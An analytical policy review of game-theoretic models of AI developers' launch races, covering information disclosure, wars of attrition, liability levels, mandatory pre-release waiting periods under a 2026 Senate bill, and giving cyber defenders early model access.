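Developers also keep safety test results private, which affects timing differently from secrecy about progress. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) considers companies deciding whether to invest in the same kind of project, which is either sound for everyone or flawed for everyone. Each company runs its own tests, which will eventually reveal the flaw if there is one. Only the first company to invest can earn anything.

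When companies keep bad results to themselves, a company can't tell whether a rival that hasn't moved is still testing or has found a flaw and given up. The company that moves first is therefore more likely to have a flawed project than its own tests suggest, which economists call the winner's curse. Companies respond by testing for longer before they invest.

Suppose two companies are considering a project that has an even chance of being sound, and each company's tests reveal flaws at a rate of 0.8 per period. Investing costs 0.7 and a sound project pays 1, so a company must be 70 percent confident before it invests. The companies invest at date 0.53 if they publish every bad result, but neither invests before 1.06 if they publish none. Publication halves the minimum wait because each company learns from both sets of tests.

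A flawed project has the same 43 percent chance of going ahead under compulsory publication as under secrecy. Companies that learn faster stop testing sooner, because competition pushes them to invest as soon as they are 70 percent confident. Compulsory publication would therefore bring the launch forward without making it safer. If a flawed launch hurts the public much more than it hurts the company, secrecy is better, but only because it delays the harm.

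This result holds only for identical companies in a winner-takes-all market. Bobtcheff and colleagues also study two companies that publish bad results at different rates, in a market that leaves something for the loser. The company that publishes less has an advantage, because it learns more from its rival than its rival learns from it. In this case, publishing some bad results can be beneficial, and the best amount increases as the loser's share grows. Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend that regulators reduce the reward for winning before they promote openness.

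For AI, much depends on how often competing models share the same flaw. OpenAI's announcement that it was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was a warning to other developers only to the extent that they had trained their own models similarly. California's rules would not have produced such a warning, because a developer doesn't have to publish the tests of a model it abandons.

### Do more rivals mean earlier launches?

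Qi argues that adding developers brings the first launch forward. The first developer to launch gets 70 percent of the market however many rivals it has, and the others split the remaining 30 percent equally. As the number of developers grows, following becomes less attractive while leading stays just as profitable. By Qi's formula, the first launch moves from 0.38 with two developers to 0.17 with three, 0.11 with four and 0.08 with five.

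Qi calls this the "concentration paradox". Competition authorities normally want more companies in a market, because competition lowers prices and improves products. But if more companies also mean hastier launches, an authority that blocks a merger or helps a new developer enter could make AI less safe. Policies that slow development may have drawbacks too. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of government efforts to slow AI development warn that such efforts could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

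Qi's result depends on the assumption that the leader's share stays at 70 percent however many rivals it has. If the leader instead always gets 7/3 times as much as each follower, as it does with two developers, then with three developers it gets 54 percent of the market and each follower gets 23 percent. Additional rivals then reduce the rewards for leading and following in the same proportion, and the first launch stays at 0.38 however many rivals there are.

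The effect can also disappear or reverse in other preemption games. In *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013) examine a market in which companies compete by choosing how much to produce. Adding competitors beyond two does not bring the first entry forward, although all later entries come earlier than is best for society. In their 2014 example, adding a third company delayed the first adoption from 10.1 to 11.0, because the race for second place shortened the time a leader could expect to be alone.

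A second developer close behind the first matters a great deal in all of these games, while the effect of a third or fourth depends on how the market divides. Authorities would need to know whether new developers take customers mainly from the leader or from the other followers. If most come from the leader, competition policy and safety may not conflict.

### Does an earlier launch mean a less safe model?

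The paradox also depends on quality and safety improving together. Qi assumes that the harm from a model falls as its quality rises, and that a perfect model causes none. In the worked example, harm is (1 − q)², so it falls from 0.46 for a model launched at time 0.38 to less than 0.01 for one launched at time 2.40. If society gives this harm the same weight as the value to customers, the best launch date is 2.64. That is only slightly later than a lone developer would choose, so the race causes nearly all of the excess haste in the example.

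Qi's assumption is reasonable for faults that developers reduce as they work, such as false answers or a tendency to ignore instructions, but much less so for dangerous abilities. A model that is better at programming is usually better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and as *The Oracle's Gambit* points out, a public release gives the model to attackers as well as defenders. Fudenberg and Koh assume nearly the opposite of Qi. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk of disaster can rise but never falls as the technology advances. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on how far the technology is ahead of safety research.

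If more capable models are more dangerous, a developer that launches early releases a weaker and possibly less dangerous model. Having fewer rivals would then not guarantee safer launches, because developers could use the extra time to make their models more capable. Qi's conclusion holds if developers use that time for testing and repairs, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

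## When does a developer prefer to let a rival launch first?

Developers enter a war of attrition, each waiting for another to launch first, when a follower gains more from watching the leader than it loses in customers. How long they wait depends on how much they lose by delaying and how much they would gain by launching second.

### How long each side holds out

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, first analysed the war of attrition, in which two animals display without touching each other and the one that keeps going longer wins. Economists later applied the idea to price wars and bargaining, and Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) generalised it in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*. Each of two players chooses when to give in. A player gains less by giving in later, but at any moment does better if the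 other gives in first. For AI developers, giving in means launching, or filing for review if review comes before launch.

Suppose developer A is deciding whether to wait one more day before launching. Waiting costs A some revenue, but B might launch that day and give A the advantage of going second. If the chance of that were high, A would certainly wait, and if it were low, A would launch at once. Both developers can keep waiting, each unsure what the other will do, only if the expected gain from another day equals its cost. The expected gain is B's launch rate multiplied by A's gain from going second, so B's launch rate must equal A's cost of waiting divided by A's gain from going second.

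If a model's lifetime revenue is $500 million and each week of waiting loses 2 percent of it, the lower of the two estimates from the OpenRouter data, waiting costs each developer $10 million a week. If going second is worth $80 million, each developer launches at a rate of 1/8 a week. A developer whose rival never launched would hold out for eight weeks on average. The two developers' combined rate is 1/4 a week, so the first launch comes after four weeks on average. The chance that neither has launched after eight weeks is 14 percent.

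On average, the developers spend as much on waiting as they can expect to gain from it. Over four weeks, each spends an average of $40 million for an even chance of winning $80 million. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) derive the same result for Maynard Smith's contest, where a player that holds out can expect to gain no more than one that gives in immediately.

A reviewer can lengthen the contest by taking longer to review the first AI model submitted. If the first filer faces five extra weeks of review, the other developer saves another $50 million by going second, and its gain rises to $130 million. Each then files at a rate of 1/13 a week, and the first filing comes after 6.5 weeks on average instead of four. The leader's launch comes 7.5 weeks later, 2.5 because the developers wait longer to file and five because of the extra review. The developers could use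 the 2.5 weeks for more testing, but nothing in the model makes them do so.

When the developers' waiting costs differ, the formula also implies, counterintuitively, that the one that loses more by waiting launches at a lower rate. This is because each developer's launch rate has to keep its rival undecided, so it depends on the rival's costs. If waiting costs A $20 million a week and B $10 million, B launches at a rate of 1/4 and A at 1/8.

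Hendricks and colleagues show that there are always equilibria without a drawn-out contest. In one kind, a developer launches immediately because it is sure that the other won't, and the other benefits from going second without having to wait. This might happen if one developer is known for never going first. If both would rather never launch than launch first, both can hold out to the end, which for an AI model might be when its successor makes it obsolete.

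*The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2019) shows that if the cost of holding out fluctuates and the players get different payoffs from giving in, the random waiting disappears and only the equilibria with definite plans remain. Both conditions are likely to hold for AI developers, so the formula is a better guide to what makes them hesitate than to how many weeks they will wait. If a developer already plans to file immediately, five extra weeks of review won't change its filing date unless the delay makes leading unprofitable.

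### What a follower can learn

A follower can learn from the leader's launch how a model fails in use. Millions of customers try things that testers didn't think of, and some of them try to do harm. The leader's failures help the follower only to the extent that the two models are alike. They also take time to appear, and the leader wins customers in the meantime. The $80 million in the example is the value of the information minus the follower's loss from those customers going to the leader.

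The follower can also learn from the first filer's review what the authority wants. The first filer has to find out how the authority interprets a vague standard and which extra tests it will ask for. In some medical markets, first entrants have waited longer for approval than later ones. How much the follower learns depends on what becomes public. It can copy the approach in a report published under California's law, but it learns less from a full report sent to the EU's AI Office. In China, it can see that a rival has passed but not what unsuccessful applicants got wrong.

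The public's reaction is harder to predict from tests than either of these. A leader's launch shows what customers will pay for a new ability, whether they object to it, and whether politicians respond with new rules. A follower can use this information to adjust its price, safeguards or choice of countries before its own launch.

### When both companies rush and when both wait

The two-period model by Choi and colleagues includes the advantages of both launching first and learning from a rival. A launch in the first period shows everyone whether the company's AI model is safe. If it isn't, the company withdraws it, so the harm lasts for one period. Tests never flag a safe model as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one, and each company keeps its results private. The two AI models' risks can be unrelated, identical or anything in between.

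A company that waited may have to weigh its rival's failure against its own clean test results. Suppose the initial risk that a model is unsafe is 15 percent, the two models are halfway between unrelated and identical, and the liability is six times one period's profit. The company should then launch only if the chance that its model is unsafe is below one in seven. If its tests catch 75 percent of unsafe models, that chance is 25 percent after the rival's failure, and the company stays out. If they catch 95 percent, the chance is 6 percent and it launches. A rival's experience therefore matters most to a company whose own tests are weak.

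In the simplest case, tests are perfect and risks are identical. A sound model again earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, a flawed one costs 600 in liability, the chance of a flaw is 15 percent, and both periods count equally. An early launch has an expected loss of 5 in the first period (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 600 = −5). Tests would reveal the same flaw without any liability, so the two companies together do best if both wait.

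Whether developers wait depends on how much of the market the leader keeps. If it keeps 60 percent, a lone leader's expected payoff is 85 percent of 160 minus 15 percent of 600, or 46. Its follower's is 85 percent of 40, or 34. The table gives each company's expected payoff for three market shares, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Leader's share | Launches alone | Waits while rival launches | Both launch | Both wait | Equilibrium |
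|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.0 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | Both launch |
| 55% | 41.8 | 38.3 | 40.0 | 42.5 | Both launch, or both wait |
| 52% | 39.2 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 42.5 | Both wait |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by launching if the leader's share is 60 percent and more by waiting if it is 52 percent. The exact cutoffs are 55.9 percent for launching and 52.9 percent for waiting. A small change in the leader's share can therefore reverse the outcome, and nobody has measured that share precisely for frontier models. Rushing reduces each company's earnings only from 42.5 to 40, but it raises the public's chance of receiving a flawed model from zero to 15 percent.

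### Fear of missing out

In the middle row, each company does best by copying the other. If B waits, A earns 42.5 by waiting and 41.8 by launching. If B launches, A earns 40 by launching and 38.3 by waiting. Both would be better off if both waited, but a company that expects its rival to launch will launch too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and find that it makes companies rush under a much wider range of conditions.

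A rule could prevent this kind of rush simply by leading each company to expect the other to wait, because neither would then want to launch early. In the top row, a company would launch even if it expected its rival to wait, so a rule would have to be enforceable.

Fear of missing out has this effect partly because the model splits liability between companies that launch together. A company that launches alone expects to lose 5 in the first period, while two that launch together expect to lose 2.5 each. Splitting liability makes sense if the harm from a flaw grows with the number of users, since each company then causes harm in proportion to its market share. It makes less sense for a disaster that either company's AI system could cause alone. If each company had to pay the full 600, launching together would leave each with an expected loss of 5 over the two periods. One company would then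 launch early and the other would wait, given a leader's share of 60 percent.

### Why similar models make rushing more likely

When tests are good, having similar models makes companies less careful, even though each can learn a lot from the other's launch. Launching first protects a company's market share only if the rival also has a sound model and enters later. If the rival's model is flawed, a company with a sound one gets the whole second-period market whether it launched early or not.

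When each model has a 15 percent chance of a flaw, both are sound 72 percent of the time if their flaws are unrelated and 85 percent of the time if they are identical. If the leader keeps 56 percent of the market, 6 points more than an equal split, the expected gain from leading is 4.3 points with unrelated flaws and 5.1 with identical ones. A company that launches early alone loses 5 points in the first period, so only companies whose models have identical flaws will launch even if they expect their rivals to wait.

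When tests are weak, similarity between models makes free-riding more tempting, because a rival's launch can reveal a flaw that a company's own tests would miss. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity generally makes rushing or free-riding more common, depending on which the conditions already favour. Even without similar models, a company may wait in the hope of having the market to itself if the leader has little lasting advantage and its model is likely to fail.

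### From rushing to free-riding as risk rises

When the risk is low, the expected loss from an early launch is small, and the leader's extra market share can outweigh it. As the risk rises, each company would rather let the other bear the loss and learn from the result. If the risk rises further, the loss outweighs anything the companies could learn, so neither launches early and neither wants the other to.

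Choi and colleagues calculate where these stages begin when liability is only one period's profit and both periods count equally. Suppose the leader keeps 75 percent of the market. When the risk is below 50 percent, an early launch is profitable from the start, so launching early suits both companies. Companies may rush when the risk is between 50 and 60 percent and free-ride when it is between 60 and 73 percent, depending on the quality of the tests and the similarity of the models. Above 73 percent, neither launches early, which is also best for the pair. These calculations assume that companies avoid the worse equilibrium when there are two.

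When the liability is higher, the changes occur at lower risks. In the next table, the flaws are again identical and the liability is again 600, but the tests now catch only 75 percent of flawed models and the leader keeps 55 percent of the market.

| Chance of a flaw | What the companies do early | What would be best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15.5% | Both launch | At least one launches |
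| 15.5% to 18.3% | One launches and the other waits | At least one launches |
| 18.3% to 22.9% | Neither launches | At least one launches |
| Above 22.9% | Neither launches | Neither launches |

At a 20 percent risk, for example, a lone leader would expect to earn 4 and its follower 36, for a total of 40. If both wait, they expect 13.8 each, for a total of 27.6. They would earn more together if one launched, but neither wants to be the one that earns 4. A payment from the follower to the leader could solve the problem, though competitors rarely make such deals and competition law may forbid them.

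Better tests don't necessarily lead to later launches. When the risk is 15 percent, the flaws are identical and the leader's share is 60 percent, both companies launch early whether their tests catch 75 percent of flaws or all of them. Launching early is best for the pair with the weaker tests, because the market reveals more than the tests would, but with perfect tests they would do better to test first. A government that paid for better tests in this situation would not get the companies to use them.

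### How much liability makes a developer wait?

Liability makes an early launch less attractive. Choi and colleagues set a company's profit at 1, the benefit that customers receive beyond what they pay at C, and the damage done by an unsafe model at D. Society compares a possible gain of 1 + C with a possible loss of D, while the company compares a gain of 1 with a liability of L. The two comparisons give the same answer if L = D/(1 + C), so the right liability is less than the full damage whenever C is positive.

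If customers gain 200 for every 100 of profit and a flaw does 1,800 of damage, the right liability is 1,800 divided by 3, or 600. Making the developer pay all 1,800 would deter it from launching some models that would do more good than harm, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. The liability should rise in proportion to the damage.

The rule also works for two companies acting together, but not for rivals. At a liability of 600, both companies in the worked case still rush if the leader keeps 60 percent of the market. Both waiting becomes a possible outcome above 623 and the only outcome above 680. If the leader keeps 75 percent, liability must exceed 850 to rule out a rush.

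The extra liability does no harm when tests are perfect, because a company can avoid paying it by waiting. When tests miss some flaws, a higher liability also discourages companies from launching sound models in the second period. It makes them less willing to launch first too, so it can replace a rush with free-riding.

Free-riding can harm or help the public, depending on the possible damage. At the 20 percent risk in the last table, with liability at 600 and damage at 1,800, society would gain from an early launch, so it loses when neither company will lead. If the damage were 2,500, society would be better off with both companies waiting. More generally, Choi and colleagues find that when the possible damage is very large and the two periods count about equally, society does best if neither company launches early. Any reluctance to lead then benefits society, even if it reduces the companies'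 profits.

Liability also has practical limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a court has to connect the harm to a particular model. Companies may also judge the risks differently from a regulator. Choi and colleagues cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who conclude that a tax on expected harm is not enough when the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, and who propose separate rules for limited experiments and public release.

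Reducing the leader's advantage would address the race more directly. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wider access to computing power so that researchers try more varied approaches. Support for open-weight models doesn't fit well with their analysis, which assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Choi and colleagues also accept that governments may have little influence over market shares or how similar AI models are, and that direct regulation based on risk may be necessary.

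### Stopping development is a different choice

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies when two companies stop advancing a dangerous technology, and in it a company can also want to go second. Both advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and a disaster on the way would end profits for both. A company that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built but loses ground if its rival continues. The danger ends once both have stopped.

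If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. When the two are level and one stands still, the other advances only while the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, if another month of progress would raise its profit by 5 percent, it stops when that month carries about a 5 percent risk. Either company can then stop first without falling behind, because the other will see it stop and has no reason to go on alone. This limit is not safe for society, because the companies consider only their own profits, and a 5 percent monthly risk of disaster could be far too high for everyone else.

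This logic is weaker when companies are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the rival notices, the company that stopped keeps losing ground and the danger continues. If noticing takes long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and both may race until there is a disaster. If it takes less time, both eventually stop, but each tries to make the other stop first. The company that stops second gains only what it can earn before it learns that the other has stopped, so the contest is shorter when companies notice sooner.

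In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, companies discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a company's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and continued racing would bring disaster after one year on average. Endless racing is then self-enforcing only if a company takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With these numbers, slow observation alone doesn't explain why companies would fail to stop.

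Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. Two companies could still agree to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. If companies can observe each other's decisions faster, they lose less by waiting for proof, which can destroy the agreement. Even faster observation helps again, because a company that stops first can expect a reasonable rival to follow quickly.

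Suppose each company in the same example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive, an agreement to stop together can hold, though endless racing is also possible. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it takes less than 7 months, a company can gain by stopping first, and endless racing is no longer certain. More transparency is therefore harmful at first, but in this example only when each company puts the chance that its rival is reasonable within a narrow range, between about 7 and 12 percent.

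### What carries over to launches

A developer that promises another month of testing resembles a company that stops first in *Racing to Ruin*. It gives up revenue or market position, and it benefits from a rival's restraint only if the rival follows. Each would like proof that the other is holding back. That proof is hard to get because outsiders can see a launch on the day it happens but can't easily see whether a company is still testing or has decided to file.

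When companies wait for each other to stop development, the technology becomes more dangerous every day, whereas a delay in launching keeps the public from being exposed to either model and may allow more testing. A regulator would therefore want to shorten the wait to stop development but might welcome a longer wait to launch. A follower also learns from a launch whether the leader's model is safe, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it does not learn this from a rival's decision to stop development.

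*Racing to Ruin* mostly assumes that the danger ends when development does, but a launch may create a danger that lasts. The paper briefly considers technology that stays dangerous after both companies have stopped developing it. In that case, a company considers only how much further progress would add to the existing danger. A high but steady risk doesn't stop the race, and a higher level of risk can even prolong it, because companies that may soon lose everything have less to protect. If launched models pose this kind of lasting danger, companies may become less cautious as more dangerous models come into use.

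The limit on the race also depends on developers stopping permanently, but a developer can resume a paused project or bring forward a postponed launch. Fudenberg and Koh note that if companies can restart, threats to restart may keep the race going past the limit or persuade both companies to stop earlier.

### Progress that rivals can't see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a lag before rivals see new abilities makes it harder for companies to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh also calculate the longest lag at which companies can still do so. They assume that new abilities stay hidden until release, and profits and danger begin only then. A company that secretly races ahead of safety research builds a lead proportional to the lag, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing too.

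Companies can sustain restraint regardless of the lag if the danger of getting ahead of safety research is high enough, and can't sustain it at any lag if the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if the lag stays below a limit, and the threat of a race deters both companies from abandoning it.

The maximum lag is sensitive to the risk of disaster. Suppose a week of progress at full speed raises a company's profits by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent, future profits lose 5 percent of their value a week, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If being ahead of safety research carries a 1 percent risk of disaster each week, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 15 weeks. At a weekly risk of 0.7 percent the maximum is 5 weeks, and at 1.4 percent it is 48 weeks. Developers that disagree even slightly about the risk could therefore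 disagree about whether restraint is possible.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. They suggest using outside evaluators, such as staff from the research organisation METR, who work inside a company and track its unreleased models. A safety review could serve the same purpose by disclosing to rivals how far a filed model had advanced. If the review kept that information secret and only delayed the launch, it would lengthen the lag between finishing a model and releasing it. In the example with a five-week limit, a four-week wait would be enough to end restraint between companies whose lag was already two weeks.

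## Does a fixed waiting period lengthen testing or rush filings?

A fixed waiting period should neither lengthen testing nor rush filings if every developer faces the same wait and must stop changing its model at filing. Each developer then files on the day it would otherwise have launched, and launches when the wait ends. Qi claims that any such wait makes developers file early and release worse models, but that claim rests on a mistake in the proof. Developers can still file early for other reasons, most importantly competition from a rival that the rule doesn't cover.

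### Qi's case against waiting periods

Qi assumes that a developer must freeze its model at filing and then wait a fixed time before launching, and that the first to launch still gets 70 percent of the market. Qi argues that developers will keep the launch date that competition would have produced without the wait, and will file early enough to finish the wait by then.

In the basic example, where the first launch comes at 0.38, a wait of 0.19 would bring the filing forward to 0.19 and lower the launched model's quality from 0.32 to 0.17. If the wait were 0.38 or longer, developers would file on the first day, before they had built anything. Qi considers this the paper's most striking result and concludes that governments should regulate quality, not timing.

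### Why the filing date stays where it was

A wait of 0.19 that applies to both developers reduces the present value of every payoff by about 1.9 percent, whether the developer leads or follows. Leading at 0.38 and following at 2.40 each earn a developer 0.211 instead of 0.215. Because the two are still equally profitable, the first developer still files at 0.38, with the same quality of 0.32, and launches at 0.57. The second still files at 2.40 and launches at 2.59.

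Qi nearly derives this result in the appendix. Qi divides both payoffs by their common factor and finds that the filing date must satisfy the same condition as the launch date did without a rule, which puts the filing at 0.38. But Qi then places the launch at 0.38 instead and subtracts the waiting period to get the filing date, which assumes that the launch date can't move.

The payoffs confirm the mistake. A developer that filed first at 0.19 would earn 0.118, while one that let its rival go first and filed at 2.40 would earn 0.211, so neither would want to file first. With a wait of 0.38, Qi's developers would file models of zero quality and earn nothing, though either could earn about 0.21 by testing until 2.40.

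The correction also changes Qi's estimate of the effect on society. Qi adds up the value of both models to customers, subtracts the harm, and discounts the total. The result is −0.587 without a rule and −1.144 with a wait of 0.19. If the developers file at 0.38 instead, the second figure becomes −0.576, slightly better than with no rule. The improvement comes from later launches rather than safer models, because each launch at this quality does more harm than good.

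Those figures rest on Qi's assumption that both developers launch together. If one files at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, as the game implies, the total is 0.057 without a wait and 0.056 with one. The wait is then slightly harmful because it also postpones a good model.

This result holds for any constant rate at which a waiting model loses value, including the 2 to 7 percent a week estimated from the OpenRouter data. It assumes that each developer sees when the other files. If filings are secret, a developer may freeze an unfinished model without knowing that its rival filed a week earlier, and then launch second with a poor product. Letting developers withdraw a filing and submit a better model later would limit that loss.

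### Rules without a freeze

Qi also concludes that a wait during which developers may keep improving their models would delay the launch and raise quality, but this doesn't follow either. A developer can file at 0.19, continue testing during the wait, and launch at 0.38 with the same quality as before, 0.32. It files earlier by exactly the length of the wait, as Qi predicted for a rule with a freeze, but without testing any less.

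Only a wait longer than 0.38 would delay the first launch in this case. With a wait of 1, for example, no developer could launch before date 1, when quality reaches 0.63. The rule would then set a minimum development time, provided the reviewer accepted filings from developers that had barely started.

Without a freeze on changes to the model, the reviewer may spend the waiting period examining a model quite unlike the one customers get. A rolling filing, in which the developer submits new versions and test results as they become ready, reduces this problem because the reviewer can begin early and follow the changes. But a developer could still make a large change on the last day, so the authority needs a rule about which changes restart the waiting period.

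The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The section that creates this duty doesn't bar developers from changing the model during that period, but it also doesn't explain when a changed model counts as a new one that needs another 21 days. This leaves open whether the wait would lengthen testing. Developers could use the three weeks for testing if small changes don't start a new waiting period, but otherwise they would in effect have to leave the model unchanged until release.

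The same uncertainty surrounds the voluntary 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published its framework in October.

A freeze has a further drawback when developers are unsure how a model will turn out. Qi points out that it prevents a company from responding to bad news by continuing development. If a developer discovers a fault a week after filing, it must launch the faulty model or begin again.

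### Queues, priority and start dates

A fixed waiting period can become longer for some developers if the reviewer handles one model at a time. Suppose each review takes 0.5 and two developers split the market equally whoever launches first. Both would file at 2.40 if there were no queue. With a queue, the second to file has to wait for the first review to finish, so each would like to file slightly sooner. Under Qi's functions, the first filing comes earlier, at 2.16, and the second comes at 2.66, when the reviewer is free again.

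The first developer loses little quality, because testing adds little by that stage, but the queue still creates a race to file where there was none. In the basic example, where the leader keeps 70 percent, the same queue changes nothing, because the leader files at 0.38 and its review ends at 0.88, well before the follower wants to file at 2.40. Queues are therefore most likely to rush developers that would have filed at about the same time. An authority can prevent this rush by starting each developer's waiting period on the day that developer files, as Warner's bill does, but it then needs enough staff to examine several models at once.

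Another condition for waiting periods to backfire, according to Qi, is that the benefits of being first begin at filing. This matters only when reviews vary in length, because with equal waits the first developer to file is also the first to launch. Suppose a review is equally likely to take any length of time from 10 to 40 days. If the benefits go to the first developer to launch, filing a day before a rival raises a developer's chance of getting them only from 50 to 53 percent, so it loses little by testing for an extra day. If they go to the first developer to file, filing a day earlier guarantees them.

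Customers who hear that a better model is under review might put off buying from anyone else, which would reward early filing. Without a rule against changing a model after filing, developers would then have reason to file almost anything to be first and finish the model afterwards. The reviewer would receive many unfinished models, but testing wouldn't necessarily be shorter.

A new law can also cause a rush before it takes effect. A developer without rivals would normally test until 2.40. If every launch after a certain date must wait 0.5, and that date falls between about 1.6 and 2.40, the developer earns more by launching just before it. If the date is about 1.6, the developer gives up a third of its testing to avoid the wait. This rush happens only once, and lawmakers can prevent it by applying the same review to models already on sale.

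### A rival outside the regime

The equal-wait result does not hold when only one developer has to wait. Suppose the rival will launch at time 0.8 from a country without a waiting period. The reviewed developer can still go first, but it must file early enough for its wait to end before 0.8. The next table applies Qi's functions to several lengths of wait, again assuming a freeze at filing and a 70 percent market share for the leader.

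| Wait | Filing date needed to lead | Earns by leading | Earns by following | Choice | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.356 | 0.215 | Leads | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.325 | 0.212 | Leads | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.254 | 0.208 | Leads | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.206 | Leads | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.204 | Follows, filing at 2.40 | 0.91 |

With a wait of 0.3, the developer files at 0.5 and loses 0.3 of testing. It launches on the same day as it would without the rule, but with a worse model. By Qi's measure, the harm from its launch rises from 0.20 to 0.37. Qi predicted this outcome for every waiting period with a freeze, and the prediction is correct here because the rival's date fixes the launch date.

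Once the wait exceeds about 0.42, the developer stops trying to launch first. With no reason to hurry, it tests until 2.40, and the harm from its launch falls below 0.01. A short wait can therefore rush a developer that a longer wait would slow down. The public gets the rival's model at 0.8 in either case.

The turning point is the rival's launch date minus 0.38, because the developer won't file before the date at which leading becomes the better choice. This point depends heavily on first-mover advantage. If the leader keeps only 60 percent of the market, the developer stops trying to lead once the wait exceeds 0.08. At 80 percent, it keeps trying until the wait reaches 0.60, when it files a model with a quality of only 0.18. The example's time unit doesn't correspond to any number of weeks, so these figures can't show whether 21 or 30 days is a dangerous length. But they do show that an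 authority can't assume a shorter wait is more cautious when strong competitors are outside its reach.

The example also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival learned of the filing, it could launch the day before the wait ended, and the reviewed developer would have cut its testing short and still launched second. A developer that expected this would have little reason to file early, so publishing filings could discourage rushed ones.

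### What happens during the wait

An equal waiting period with a freeze adds no testing before filing, so its value depends on how people use the time. Government evaluators may find dangers that the developer missed, but they need some way to act on them. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that Warner's bill would not require official approval before release or make developers fix anything. The agency would offer guidance that developers could ignore, so their incentives would differ from those under a review that can reject a model.

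A freeze can discourage repairs. Suppose evaluators find a fault that takes a week to fix. If there is no freeze, the developer can fix it during the wait without delaying the launch. If a freeze means the repaired model needs a new 21-day wait, the repair delays the launch by up to four weeks. At 2 to 7 percent a week, a four-week delay costs 8 to 25 percent of the model's lifetime revenue. The developer may prefer to launch with the fault and repair it afterwards.

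The bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, or $2.1 million over 21 days. For a model with a lifetime revenue of $500 million, three weeks of delay would cost roughly $29 million to $98 million, so the minimum fine alone would not make a developer wait. The bill relies more on its other provisions. The attorney general would notify the developer, which would then have seven days to withdraw the model and give the agency access before facing enforcement.

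Outsiders can also use the time to protect themselves. The bill would let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that make their software, test a new model's effects on their systems before its release. Anthropic began something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations, including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, access to its Mythos model. Lawfare describes the aim of such partnerships as giving defenders a head start over attackers. Mozilla used early access to find and fix 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model. A freeze does not hinder this work, because defenders can work just as well with a finished model.

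### How much a head start helps defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026) models this use of the time. A developer gives a new model to defenders first and decides how many weeks to wait before attackers can get it. The developer can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides. The defender and attacker then race to find the same software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to build an exploit, either by finding the flaw or by working backwards from the defender's patch.

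In the paper's simulation, each step has a certain chance of success per week. The paper estimates that an attacker using Mythos Preview would take about seven weeks on average to get a working exploit. A defender with the same model would take about ten weeks to ship a patch, and users would need another nine to install it everywhere. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly twelve weeks on average, so the patch ships first. Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't give the defender this lead. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, simulated attacks became more frequent while the defender's losses hardly changed.

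The paper took the installation time from industry data. It had no measurements of the weekly chances of success, so it estimated them with an adapted Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert estimates. The experts were five copies of GPT-5.1, each told to answer as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They read results from hacking and programming tests and the developers' reports on their own models, then used these to estimate weekly success rates for five models.

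For each of the four steps from one model to the next, the paper then drew 150 sets of rates around these estimates. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of draws. The share was highest for the step to Mythos Preview and lowest for the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, where the two models' estimated abilities overlap most. When defenders had two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

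Estimates from language models can support part of this. Researchers can use them to turn scattered test results into explicit numbers, then vary those numbers to see which ones matter. In this model, the speed of writing and testing patches mattered most, and the speed of working backwards from a patch mattered least. The main argument, that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, doesn't depend on exact values.

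But the panel can't replace observations of how long real attackers and defenders take. Its members are the same model with different instructions, so they probably share errors, and the spread of their answers may understate the true uncertainty. The range of 80 to 95 percent therefore measures how robust the result is to disagreement within the panel, not the probability that early access is the right policy.

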